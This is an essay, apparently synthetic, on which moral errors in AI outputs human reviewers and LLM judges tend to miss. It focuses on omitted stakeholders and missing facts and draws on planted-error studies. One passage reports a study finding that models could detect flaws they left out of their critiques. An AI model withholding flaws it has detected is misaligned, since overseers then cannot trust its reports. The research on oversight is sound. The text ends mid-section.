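# Which moral errors in AI outputs human reviewers miss

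## What a moral error in an AI output is and how misses are counted

People ask AI systems for advice about jobs, friendships and family, and use them to draft messages, screen job applicants and moderate online forums. Many of these tasks raise moral questions, even if nobody describes them that way. Often a person, the reviewer, has to check the output before anyone uses it. How much protection this check gives depends on which defects reviewers notice.

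A moral error is a flaw that makes an AI output's moral guidance or action worse than it should be. The flaw can be in the output's facts, the parties it considers, the weight it gives to different considerations, its reasoning or its verdict. An output that recommends something respectable can still contain a moral error if it relies on a false number or ignores people its plan would harm.

In an invented case, a town council asks an AI system what to do about a quiet night bus route. The system writes a memo recommending that the town close the route and spend the money on daytime service. Each day, 4,000 daytime riders would each gain 3 minutes and 150 night riders would each lose 70. That is 12,000 minutes gained and 10,500 lost, a net gain of 1,500 if a minute counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Many people would reject that assumption, because the daytime riders would only wait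 slightly less, while the night riders would lose over an hour of sleep after a late shift. An officer at the town hall has to read the memo and decide whether to send it to the councillors.

### The parts of a moral recommendation

Philosophers who test large language models have divided moral reasoning into similar parts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked models and people to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, say how important each is, give the reason it matters, combine the reasons into a judgement, and name any other information worth seeking. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, use four abilities: finding the relevant facts, turning them into considerations (facts or principles that count for or against an option), weighing these against each other, and making a recommendation consistent with that weighing.

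Both lists describe what a good reasoner does, but a reviewer has to judge a finished document. For that purpose, it helps to treat the parties as a separate part, because forgetting a group of people is a different mistake from getting a number wrong about them. Presentation should also be its own part, since a memo can mislead by its emphasis even when every sentence in it is true. That makes six parts, each with its own typical error.

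| Part | What belongs to it | Typical error | How it could look in the bus memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The stakeholders: everyone whose interests the decision affects | A stakeholder left out | The night riders appear nowhere |
| Facts | Factual premises: claims about the world on which the verdict depends | A false factual premise | The memo gives 15 night riders instead of 150 |
| Weights | The influence of each interest on the verdict | Skewed weighing | The 70 lost minutes appear, and count for nothing |
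| Reasoning | The steps from considerations to verdict | Reasons that do not support the verdict | The memo argues that large losses to a few outweigh small gains to many, then recommends closure |
| Verdict | The recommended action | Plainly wrong content | The memo recommends closing the route tonight, without notice |
| Presentation | The apparent strength of each position | False balance: equal standing for positions with unequal support | The memo treats it as an open question whether closure would inconvenience night riders at all |

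The reasoning can also fail through rationalization, where the output presents reasons that did not produce its verdict as if they had. Such an argument may look well constructed.

One mistake often affects several parts. If the memo leaves out the night riders, it will also lack the figure for their losses and give those losses no weight, and its verdict will look obvious. Such an error is best filed under the earliest part that a correction would have to change, which here is the parties. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mentioning a morally relevant consideration from incorporating it into the reasoning. If the memo acknowledges the night riders in its first paragraph but never returns to them, the error is in the weights, because the parties are correct.

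### Finding a defect without agreeing on the verdict

Disagreement about what is right can make moral errors hard to count. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models and found that most compare outputs with a "ground truth", despite philosophical arguments that reasonable moral disagreement rules out a definitive one. They would prefer evaluators to assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent.

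Much of the difficulty disappears once the reviewer looks at the other parts of the recommendation. A utilitarian, who adds up gains and losses, may well favour closing the night bus. A contractualist, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the plan, will probably side with the night riders. If the memo says there are 15 night riders instead of 150, it misleads both. The utilitarian counts a loss of 1,050 minutes instead of 10,500, and the contractualist considers only a tenth of the people with a complaint. If the memo omits the night riders altogether, neither can assess the plan properly. And if the memo argues for the night bus and then recommends closing it, the recommendation contradicts the argument, whichever moral theory the reviewer holds.

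A false fact, an omitted affected group and a reason that contradicts the conclusion are defects on most moral views. But people dispute whether animals or future generations count as parties, so leaving out a group is a clear error only where nobody seriously denies that the group matters. Skewed weighing is even harder to judge. It means giving a named interest more or less influence on the verdict than anyone can defend, and the defensible weights form a range. Counting a night rider's minute as equal to one daytime minute, or to three, might fall within that range, but counting it as zero falls outside it.

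Some evidence suggests that people can judge moral reasoning without first agreeing on the right conclusion. In the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025), good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas scored almost alike (0.53 and 0.55), and two experts who checked responses against specific criteria agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Broader questions seem to produce less agreement. Kilov and colleagues had members of the public compare pairs of answers on general points, such as which one weighed the moral features better, and on average 72 percent of raters took the majority side. With two options and about a dozen raters per comparison, random choices would give a little over 60 percent. The experts and the public were doing different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

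Another approach needs no answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes changing details of a scenario that should not matter morally and checking whether a model still picks out the same features. If the memo mentions the night riders when the route is number 12 but not when it is number 14, the model has made an error, whatever the right policy is. The test also doesn't need an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output. Such a judge is useful here only if someone has already shown that it notices what matters morally, which is the same ability being tested.

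Expert checklists can make a reviewer too strict. When Zhu and Lazar compared lists of considerations written by philosophers with lists written by models, each side had relevant points that the other lacked. A memo that omits an item from an expert's list is therefore defective only if that item matters to the decision.

### Three meanings of "omission"

An output has an error of omission when it leaves out something it should include, and an error of commission when it includes something wrong. Both are properties of the text. A memo that leaves out the night riders has an error of omission, and one that miscounts them has an error of commission.

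Moral philosophers use "omission" to mean allowing a harm rather than doing it. Many people judge causing a harm more harshly than letting an equal harm happen. Psychologists call this omission bias, and *OMIT the Action* (2026) is about measuring this bias in language models. If the council lets the night bus contract lapse instead of voting to close the route, that is an omission in the philosophers' sense, even though a memo describing it could still include every detail.

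In research on automation, omission and commission errors are mistakes by the human operator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. It defines a commission error as following an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary information from other sources.

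The experiment that shows the pattern best had 80 students monitor a simulated flight display, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges and map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65 percent. They knew that the aid was fallible and the instruments were not, and they even underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. The aid improved overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67, but students who had it did very poorly on the events where it was wrong, which are the ones a human check is meant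 to catch. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found complacency in both novices and experts when they had several tasks to do at once, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

The different kinds of omission can occur together. If the memo leaves out the night riders and the officer passes it because nothing alerted them to the gap, the memo contains an error of omission and the officer has committed an omission error in Skitka's sense. But the flight figures do not transfer directly to memos. The students made more commission errors than omission errors, which does not show that missing content is easier to catch than wrong content. Every event they missed was visible on their own screens, unlike a paragraph left out of a memo.

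### Miss rates, false alarms and planted errors

The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer passes. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing where the errors are, but in ordinary work nobody has a list of the errors that everyone overlooked. Researchers therefore plant errors themselves. They take material they believe is sound, put known mistakes into some copies, and give reviewers a mixture of altered and unaltered copies. They calculate the miss rate from the planted errors that reviewers fail to flag, and the false alarm rate from the unaltered copies that reviewers flag anyway.

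In practice, a miss rate depends on how skillfully the errors are planted as well as on the reviewer. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, altering some passages and deleting others, and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system missed 29 errors and the worst missed 70. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. Litvak's first batch of errors had been too easy for the models to find, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. His study tested machines checking science, but the same difficulties would arise in testing people who check moral advice.

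Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system may have scored better partly because it made more comments. One model made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 errors, while the weakest system made 125 and caught 30. A comment unrelated to any planted error could still be correct, because the original papers also had faults of their own.

Even deciding whether a reviewer has found a planted error takes judgement. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one author rechecked 132 such decisions by a panel of language models and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the author rejected, which raised the detection rate from 31.1 to 34.8 percent. False alarms are harder to score, because someone has to establish that the passage doesn't have the alleged defect. For some alleged moral errors, this could be intractable. Experts may disagree, for example,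 about whether a complaint that the memo undervalues the night riders is correct or a false alarm.

### Errors that escape easily and errors that escape often

The councillors have a different question from the researcher's. They want to know how many of the memos that reach them, after the officer's check, are flawed. Let r be the share of all outputs that contain an error, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. A share rm of all outputs is flawed and passes, and a share (1 − r)(1 − f) is sound and passes, so:

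share of passed outputs that are flawed = rm / (rm + (1 − r)(1 − f))

Suppose 5 percent of outputs are flawed (r), and a reviewer passes 70 percent of the flawed outputs (m) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones (f). Of 10,000 outputs, 500 are flawed, and the reviewer passes 350 of them. The reviewer also wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 sound outputs and passes the other 9,025. About 3.7 percent of the approved outputs (350 of 9,375) are therefore flawed, compared with 5 percent without review. The reviewer missed most of the errors, but few approved outputs are flawed because few outputs were flawed to begin with. A low share of flawed outputs after review is therefore weak evidence that the review works.

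If the miss rate stays the same but the false alarm rate rises to 30 percent, the reviewer flags flawed and sound outputs equally often. Fewer memos then pass, but 5 percent of those that do are flawed, the same share as before review. Something like this seems to happen in real decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. This is unusually direct evidence, because discrimination is a moral error on almost any view. But the experiment compares whole systems, and a discriminatory system also gives many sound recommendations, so the result does not provide a miss rate for individual errors.

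An error gets through easily when m is high, and often when the product rm is high. In a made-up example, 1 percent of memos leave out a stakeholder and reviewers miss 90 percent of those, while 20 percent of memos contain a false number and reviewers miss 30 percent of those. Out of 10,000 memos, 90 get through with a forgotten stakeholder and 600 with a false number, so false numbers get through more often even though reviewers are better at catching them. Planted-error studies estimate m but provide little evidence about r, because the researcher decides how many errors to insert. Litvak concedes that nobody knows the real mix of errors even in psychology papers. The formula also doesn't measure harm, and one forgotten stakeholder may matter more than a dozen wrong numbers.

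### Evidence from ethics boards and from other kinds of review

Few studies plant moral errors of different types and compare how often people catch each one. The nearest precedents predate language models and concern the boards that approve research on human subjects, known in the United States as institutional review boards. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1982 experiment in which Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three research protocols to 32 boards at major universities, of which 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical issues, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the specific deficiencies. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told the US Congress about an undercover test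 in which government investigators invented companies. Two boards rejected their sham protocol, and a third approved it unanimously.

Goldman and Katz's study is valuable because it planted flaws in protocols that went through real moral review, but it does not give miss rates by type of error. Every protocol contained several flaws, so an approval does not show which of them a board overlooked. The study included no sound protocols, so it cannot give a false alarm rate, and three boards are too few to estimate any rate.

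*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports an observational study of 104 protocol reviews at ordinary board meetings. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. When a protocol excluded a group of people without explicit justification, the board did not discuss the exclusion in 60 percent of cases. These protocols contained no planted problems, so silence may sometimes have meant that the members saw nothing wrong. Still, reviewers seem to attend more readily to the consent document than to the balance of risks and benefits or to who has been excluded.

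Most measured detection rates come from studies of other kinds of error, in which physicians checked AI drafts containing known mistakes, people checked facts, or programmers reviewed code. Some of those findings ought to carry over to moral errors because, whatever the subject, checking takes attention, long documents wear that attention down, and missing content is hard to notice.

The reviewer's standard may not carry over, because moral advice can change what the reviewer regards as acceptable, whereas a faulty cockpit aid leaves the gauges unchanged. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found, using 18 moral dilemmas, that AI recommendations with reasons swayed people about as much as human social pressure did, and that recommendations without reasons swayed them less. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting changes in people's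 ratings of how immoral an event was after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to shift those ratings. An officer who is persuaded by the memo that 70 minutes is a small sacrifice will let the error through without having overlooked anything. If this is common, miss rates from medicine or software will be too low for moral errors. They could also be too high, since people tend to be warier of algorithms when the moral stakes rise, as *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* also notes.

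An experiment to settle the matter would need outputs that differ in only one part, which is feasible. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) wrote replies to eight everyday dilemmas, pairing each of two decisions with each of two reasons. They kept only replies whose decision and reason independent annotators could reliably identify. When 121 participants chose which adviser to consult, the most popular adviser, with 40 percent of the choices, reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. The study measured preference, and participants did not have to find mistakes. The same design would produce miss rates and false alarm rates for each type of moral error if replies with a defect planted in a single part were mixed with sound ones.

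## Wrong content and missing content

Reviewers are often said to catch what an output gets wrong and overlook what it leaves out. The evidence supports this well for LLM judges, but for human reviewers it is thinner and mixed. Almost all of the evidence for both comes from medicine, shopping and other tasks in which the errors are not moral ones, so applying it to moral errors is an inference.

### Why a gap is harder to find than a mistake

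Suppose the bus memo gives each night rider's loss as 7 minutes instead of 70. The officer remembers that the next way home is a train more than an hour later, and queries the figure. The wrong figure itself prompts the check, because it conflicts with something the officer already knows. An officer who doesn't know the timetable, or who reads too quickly to make the comparison, will still miss the error.

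Now suppose the memo omits the 70 minutes, and every remaining sentence is true. To catch the omission, the officer has to think to ask how long the night riders would wait, search the whole memo without finding the answer, and decide that the gap matters enough to send the memo back. Nothing in the memo prompts the question, so the officer has to know what such a memo should contain from experience, a checklist or another document.

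*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference with sets. Let S be everything that belongs in a document and D everything the document contains. A wrong inclusion is in D but not in S, so a reviewer can find it by checking whether each item in D belongs. A missing item is in S but not in D, so a reviewer who only checks D will not find it. To certify that nothing is missing, the reviewer has to produce S, which is the task the document's author got wrong.

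Chen and colleagues tested language models on both tasks, using a list of 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". When asked about one word at a time, four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, scored between 0.60 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When asked for every word that fits the rule, the same models scored between 0.26 and 0.48, although the prompts included the words and the rule both times.

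These are older models answering without reasoning. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, its gap on this task shrank from 0.259 to 0.008. Reasoning helped less when the models had to write tests for code from a prose description. There it narrowed one model's gap from 0.274 to 0.096 and had no effect on GPT-5.1's. A moral memo resembles the code task more than the word list, because no short rule determines which tests belong or which considerations bear on a decision.

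### Omission neglect in human judgement

In psychology, omission neglect is the tendency to judge from the available information as if it were complete. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on it in which students evaluated products.

In the first, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. They were randomly assigned to read about either its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork or its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the comments away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not, so the comments had influenced their standards for judging bicycles.

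The second experiment tested how this affects the verdict. The 83 participants read about a car with an attractive price and three good features, and rated it from −4 to +4. Those who saw the car alone rated it 1.29 on average, while those who saw it beside another car, described by six other features, rated it 0.66. The comparison seems to have lowered ratings by reminding people what else matters in a car, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how important participants thought the three features were.

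In the third experiment, 98 business students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100 points of importance among the items on a list. Half the group had a list of nine features, the other half had a list of only the three they had read about, and both lists ended with "all other attributes". With the long list, the three familiar features received 34.7 points, which left 65.3 for everything else. People with the short list should therefore have put about 65 points under "all other attributes", but they put 19.2 there and gave the three familiar features 80.8. They also liked the car more, rating it 1.65, compared with 0.31 among people with the long list.

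The design follows a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people how often various faults stop a car from starting. When the researchers cut three faults from the list, people spread most of the missing probability across the remaining faults instead of moving it to "all other problems". A catch-all line at the end of a form evidently does little to remind people of what the form leaves out.

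Working through a full list of criteria reduced the neglect, and so did seeing a rival product described in other terms. Knowledge may also help. The 18 students who did best on a test about bicycles named, on average, 2.22 of the features they had read about and 1.78 of the others. The difference was not significant, but 18 people are too few to rely on that result. In the third experiment, participants saw the list after reading and before rating, so the result supports going through criteria before deciding. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues expected setting criteria before reading to work too, but did not test this.

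*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) lists more influences from later research, including a reader's mental load and the prominence of the criteria, and notes that an explicit warning about missing information also helps readers notice gaps. But somebody has to know about the gap to give that warning. The article's own experiments, with 476 participants in all, suggest that people in a good mood notice gaps more readily. In the first experiment, 39 students read four good points about a pen, and those in a good mood were 1.2 points less inclined to buy it on a seven-point scale. This is indirect evidence that they noticed what was missing, since a lower rating can have other causes.

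One objection to these findings is that the participants were being sensible. People usually mention what is relevant in conversation, so a reader may fairly assume that the features in a description are the ones that count. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that this would not explain why knowledgeable participants behaved differently. The reply is reasonable but rests on those same 18 people. For AI outputs, the objection may even strengthen the worry, because a reader who makes the same assumption about a memo will believe that whoever or whatever wrote it picked out the important points. If the bus memo discusses only minutes, the officer may come to think that only minutes matter in bus policy.

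A larger limitation is that nobody asked these participants to look for gaps. The experiments show what readers do by default, and a reviewer told to check an output might find more.

### LLM judges and missing facts

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify changes to a document when given the original and an edited copy. The models scored between 86.2 and 99.5 percent at identifying insertions, depending on the kind of text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9 percent when they had to identify deletions. The proposed explanation is that a model's attention mechanism relates each piece of text to other pieces, and a deleted passage leaves no piece to relate to. When the researchers put a marker where each passage had been, the models recovered much of the loss. A reviewer can't add such a marker without already knowing where the gap is.

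Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when models reviewed answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used to grade tests. The models detected planted wrong additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. On a measure that subtracts their objections to sound keys, they scored 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, and the omission score was not clearly different from zero.

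The most detailed test comes from medicine. Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the scribes' errors. Many developers check such notes with an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 pairs of notes to test what these judges detect. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy omits the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 it adds or alters something.

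Making a fact completely absent from a note was difficult. The researchers could not use doctors' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcripts. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. Almost a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44 percent of the attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

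Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean version of the same note, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where the weakest did no better than guessing, even with the benefit of comparison to the complete note.

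In ordinary work a reviewer sees a single note, with no matching note to compare it with. In this setting, the best of the eight versions flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference well within chance. Two yes-or-no versions that asked about missing information flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32 percent of the complete ones, so they flagged more notes overall without getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

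Changing the judges' instructions did little to help them detect omissions. One judge in commercial use had a line in its prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line did not help, and adding an instruction to report important omissions raised its paired discrimination only to 0.556. A program that automatically rewrote prompts produced no gain on new notes. More reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved the detection of wrong content, so the gap remained. Judges from a second model family, Google's Gemini, were better overall but had the same gap, scoring about 0.95 on wrong content and between 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

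### Listing the facts and then checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. In their first method, a model extracts the medically important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, which the rewriting program had come up with by itself. This prompt was of little use unless the model was allowed to reason.

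| Method | Planted omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Real notes with a known omission flagged | Real notes with no known defect flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving an overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| List, then check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List, then check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The single prompt, the better of the two methods, misses 63 percent of planted omissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The single prompt would flag about 37 of them and about 56 of the 900 complete notes, so most of its warnings would be false. Both methods flagged far more on real notes from commercial scribes, including more apparent false alarms. Some of those alarms were probably correct, because real notes leave out many things that the earlier audit did not record.

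Giving a judge a list of facts helped it detect omissions, but requiring a verdict on each fact helped more. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When the judge had to give a separate verdict on every fact, it reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. At the same false alarm rate, averaging caught 7.6 percent of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6 percent. A reviewer who reads down a checklist and then records a general impression may lose information in a similar way.

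Both methods failed when the note dropped the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere, usually under another heading. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. The fact is still in these notes, but a doctor who looks up the examination findings and doesn't read to the end will miss it.

The separate steps also made the system worse at its original task of detecting added or altered content. The share of facts covered gave a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on such content, because inventing something does not reduce the number of true facts in a note. The single prompt scored 0.98. Anyone who uses the step-by-step method therefore needs a second check for wrong content.

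The evidence for these results is limited. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs LLM judges in production, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions amount to bad documentation. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and an ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the method every time without knowing which verdict came from which, but that physician was also an author. The asymmetry itself is better supported, since it also appeared in *AbsenceBench* and the answer-key study, which used other materials.

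Another way of detecting omissions also requires a list, because someone has to choose which facts to test. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in a source document and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to a given summary. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method separated complete from incomplete ones with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that only read the text scored 0.64. *COVERAGE-TRACE*'s score fell to about 0.6 after an adjustment for wording changes that don't affect meaning.

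That requirement is harder to meet in moral review than in medicine. In medicine, a model can draw up the list from the transcript, which contains everything the note could have left out. The bus memo has no transcript. The officer could ask how much each person loses, what alternatives they have and how certain the figures are, and answer each question separately. But the officer has no document to confirm that these are the right questions, and even the philosophers' lists in Zhu and Lazar's comparison had gaps. The same difficulty is greater when whole groups of people are left out.

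### Physicians who missed both kinds of error

Human reviewers do not necessarily share the machines' asymmetry. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the average physician failed to correct two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy and 75 percent called them safe to use. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

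This is the most direct human evidence against the common claim, but it comes from only four drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each draft. The average miss rate was 66.6 percent, so if every physician reviewed all four drafts, no draft's rate can have been much above 71 percent. The drafts were therefore about equally hard, which may reflect the four errors the researchers chose. An obvious false dose or a subtler omission could have produced a gap in miss rates.

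The small number of physicians also limits what the study can show. If two drafts contained omissions and two contained wrong statements, each type accounts for 40 decisions. With about a third of the errors caught, the difference in catch rates between the types is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction, before allowing for differences between drafts. If these four drafts are typical, the study can rule out a gap as wide as the one between the best and worst results for LLM judges, but not a moderate one.

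The physicians may have missed wrong and missing content equally often because they knew what a reply to a patient should contain and could check for omissions, as the knowledgeable cyclists seem to have done. Or they may have skimmed. Wrong statements are easier to catch only if the reader compares them with something, and a busy physician who trusts the draft may not open the patient's record to do so. The high miss rates for wrong statements fit the second explanation better. An officer who approves dozens of memos might also skim, and so catch wrong content no more often than missing content.

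Other studies suggest that people catch more omissions when they have something to check against. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues, in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4 percent of omissions. They also cite one by Shen and colleagues, in which twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8 percent of missing words in reports, with individual rates from 42 to 92 percent. Missing words are easier to find than missing facts because the sentence around them often stops making sense. In a test of wrong content, two physicians judged whether short clinical texts contained an error and were right 81 and 69 percent of the time. These tasks differ too much to show whether people catch wrong content and missing content at different rates.

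### Open prejudice and plainly harmful advice

If a wrong statement is easier to catch when the reader already knows better, some moral errors should be very easy to catch. A memo that calls the night riders lazy, or advises the council to lie to them, makes the error explicit, and nearly every reader knows enough to object. Reviewers seem likely to miss few errors of this kind, but few measured rates are available, and the existing evidence gives some reasons for caution.

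People often disagree about what counts as open prejudice. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked two groups of internet users whether potentially hateful messages were hate speech, and showed one group a definition first. Agreement was very low overall, and the definition did not improve it. The study shows that fewer cases are clear-cut than one might expect, but the messages were written by people and many were presumably borderline, so it is not evidence that anyone would overlook a slur.

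Prejudice can also be severe without being visible in any single output. In the EU Policy Lab experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as a fair one. A single recommendation from such a system may look ordinary, because every hiring recommendation favors one applicant over another. It is discriminatory if it would have been different had the applicant been of another sex or nationality. To see that, the reviewer would need the system's recommendation for an applicant who differed only in that respect.

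As with paired discrimination and single-note detection, researchers have a matching output to compare against and the reviewer doesn't. But when the output comes from a machine, the reviewer can easily produce a match by changing the applicant's name and running the system again. The error then becomes a visible difference between two texts, at least when the changed detail should not matter.

Reviewers may also seldom see the errors that are easiest to spot. Developers train their models to avoid slurs and instructions for violence, so the remaining errors are more likely to be subtle. Rejecting every openly offensive draft shows some vigilance, but it is little evidence of how a reviewer would handle a polite memo that leaves something out.

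### Model-written critiques as an aid to reviewers

A model can point out possible flaws and leave the decision to a human reviewer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reports that people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they read critiques from models trained to write them. Some of the flaws were in summaries that people had written to mislead. The paper also reports signs that the models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques.

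CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), did the same for code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63 percent of cases when the code contained naturally occurring errors, and it caught more bugs than the contractors did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

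In Litvak's test of AI systems that review psychology papers, the errors that every system missed were all deletions. The LLM judges in the clinical benchmark were also far better at catching wrong content than omissions. AI assistants are therefore likely to help reviewers least with omissions, where nothing on the page points to the error.

The list-then-check methods can partly solve this problem, but the form of the warning matters. The single prompt returns only a score below ten, so a doctor has to reread the whole note. The step-by-step method names the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, which the doctor can check in seconds. It flagged 45 real notes with a known omission, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the recorded omission. It costs 45 cents a note, compared with less than 5 cents for the single prompt. Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors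 who receive these warnings correct more notes.

People also have to recognise a good warning. In a study by Bergman and colleagues that Fox and colleagues summarise, ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. They agreed only modestly, with a coefficient of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. People seem unlikely to agree more about moral objections. An officer who reads that the memo "gives too little weight to lost sleep" has to decide whether that is a defect or a difference of opinion.

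A critic might even make a reviewer worse at finding omissions. The students in Skitka's flight experiment missed far more of the unannounced events with an automated aid than without one. If an officer comes to rely on a critic that is good at catching false figures but poor at catching omissions, they may assume the memo is complete when it reports no omissions. Even a careful officer could make this mistake, because the critic would usually be right about the errors it does report.

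Corrections made after a critique can add to the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a review process that can only flag what is present will remove wrong items without restoring missing ones, so the document leaves out more and more. In the bus memo, the critic might correctly object that the figure of 7 lost minutes is false. If the system responds by deleting the sentence, the critic has nothing left to object to, and the officer receives a memo that contains no false statement but omits how long the night riders would wait.

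## People and considerations left out

A critic that deletes a false figure from the bus memo leaves a gap in its facts. Deleting the night riders themselves leaves a bigger gap and a tidier memo. The new version might read:

> The night route is quiet. Closing it would free money for daytime service. With that money, 4,000 daytime riders would each save 3 minutes a day, or 12,000 minutes in all. The council should close the route.

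This version leaves out the losses that should be subtracted from the 12,000 minutes, so the case for closure looks eight times as strong as in the original memo, even though every factual sentence can be true. An officer who checks the figures will find them correct, and may trust the memo more as a result.

The night riders are now an omitted stakeholder, meaning a person or group that the output does not mention even though the decision affects their interests enough to matter to the choice.

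### When leaving someone out is an error

A group can safely go unmentioned when the effect is small for each member and small in total. Both utilitarians and contractualists should be able to accept this test. For example, closing the route also makes a little work for the firm that prints the timetables, and councillors don't need to hear about that. A small effect on each person is not enough by itself to justify leaving a group out. Three minutes matters little to any one daytime rider, but the memo's whole case rests on those minutes because there are 4,000 daytime riders.

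A memo that names the night riders and then ignores them has left nobody out, so its error belongs with the weights.

An omission is harder to spot when a memo discusses the night riders but leaves out their best objection. Suppose the memo says that 150 people would wait longer but can plan around the new times. It does not mention that the wait falls at two in the morning, outside a locked station. An officer working from a list of affected groups would tick off the night riders and read on. The officer would have to know what those nights are like to notice the missing objection, but would only have to remember that people ride the bus at night to notice a missing group.

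### How often models name only one party

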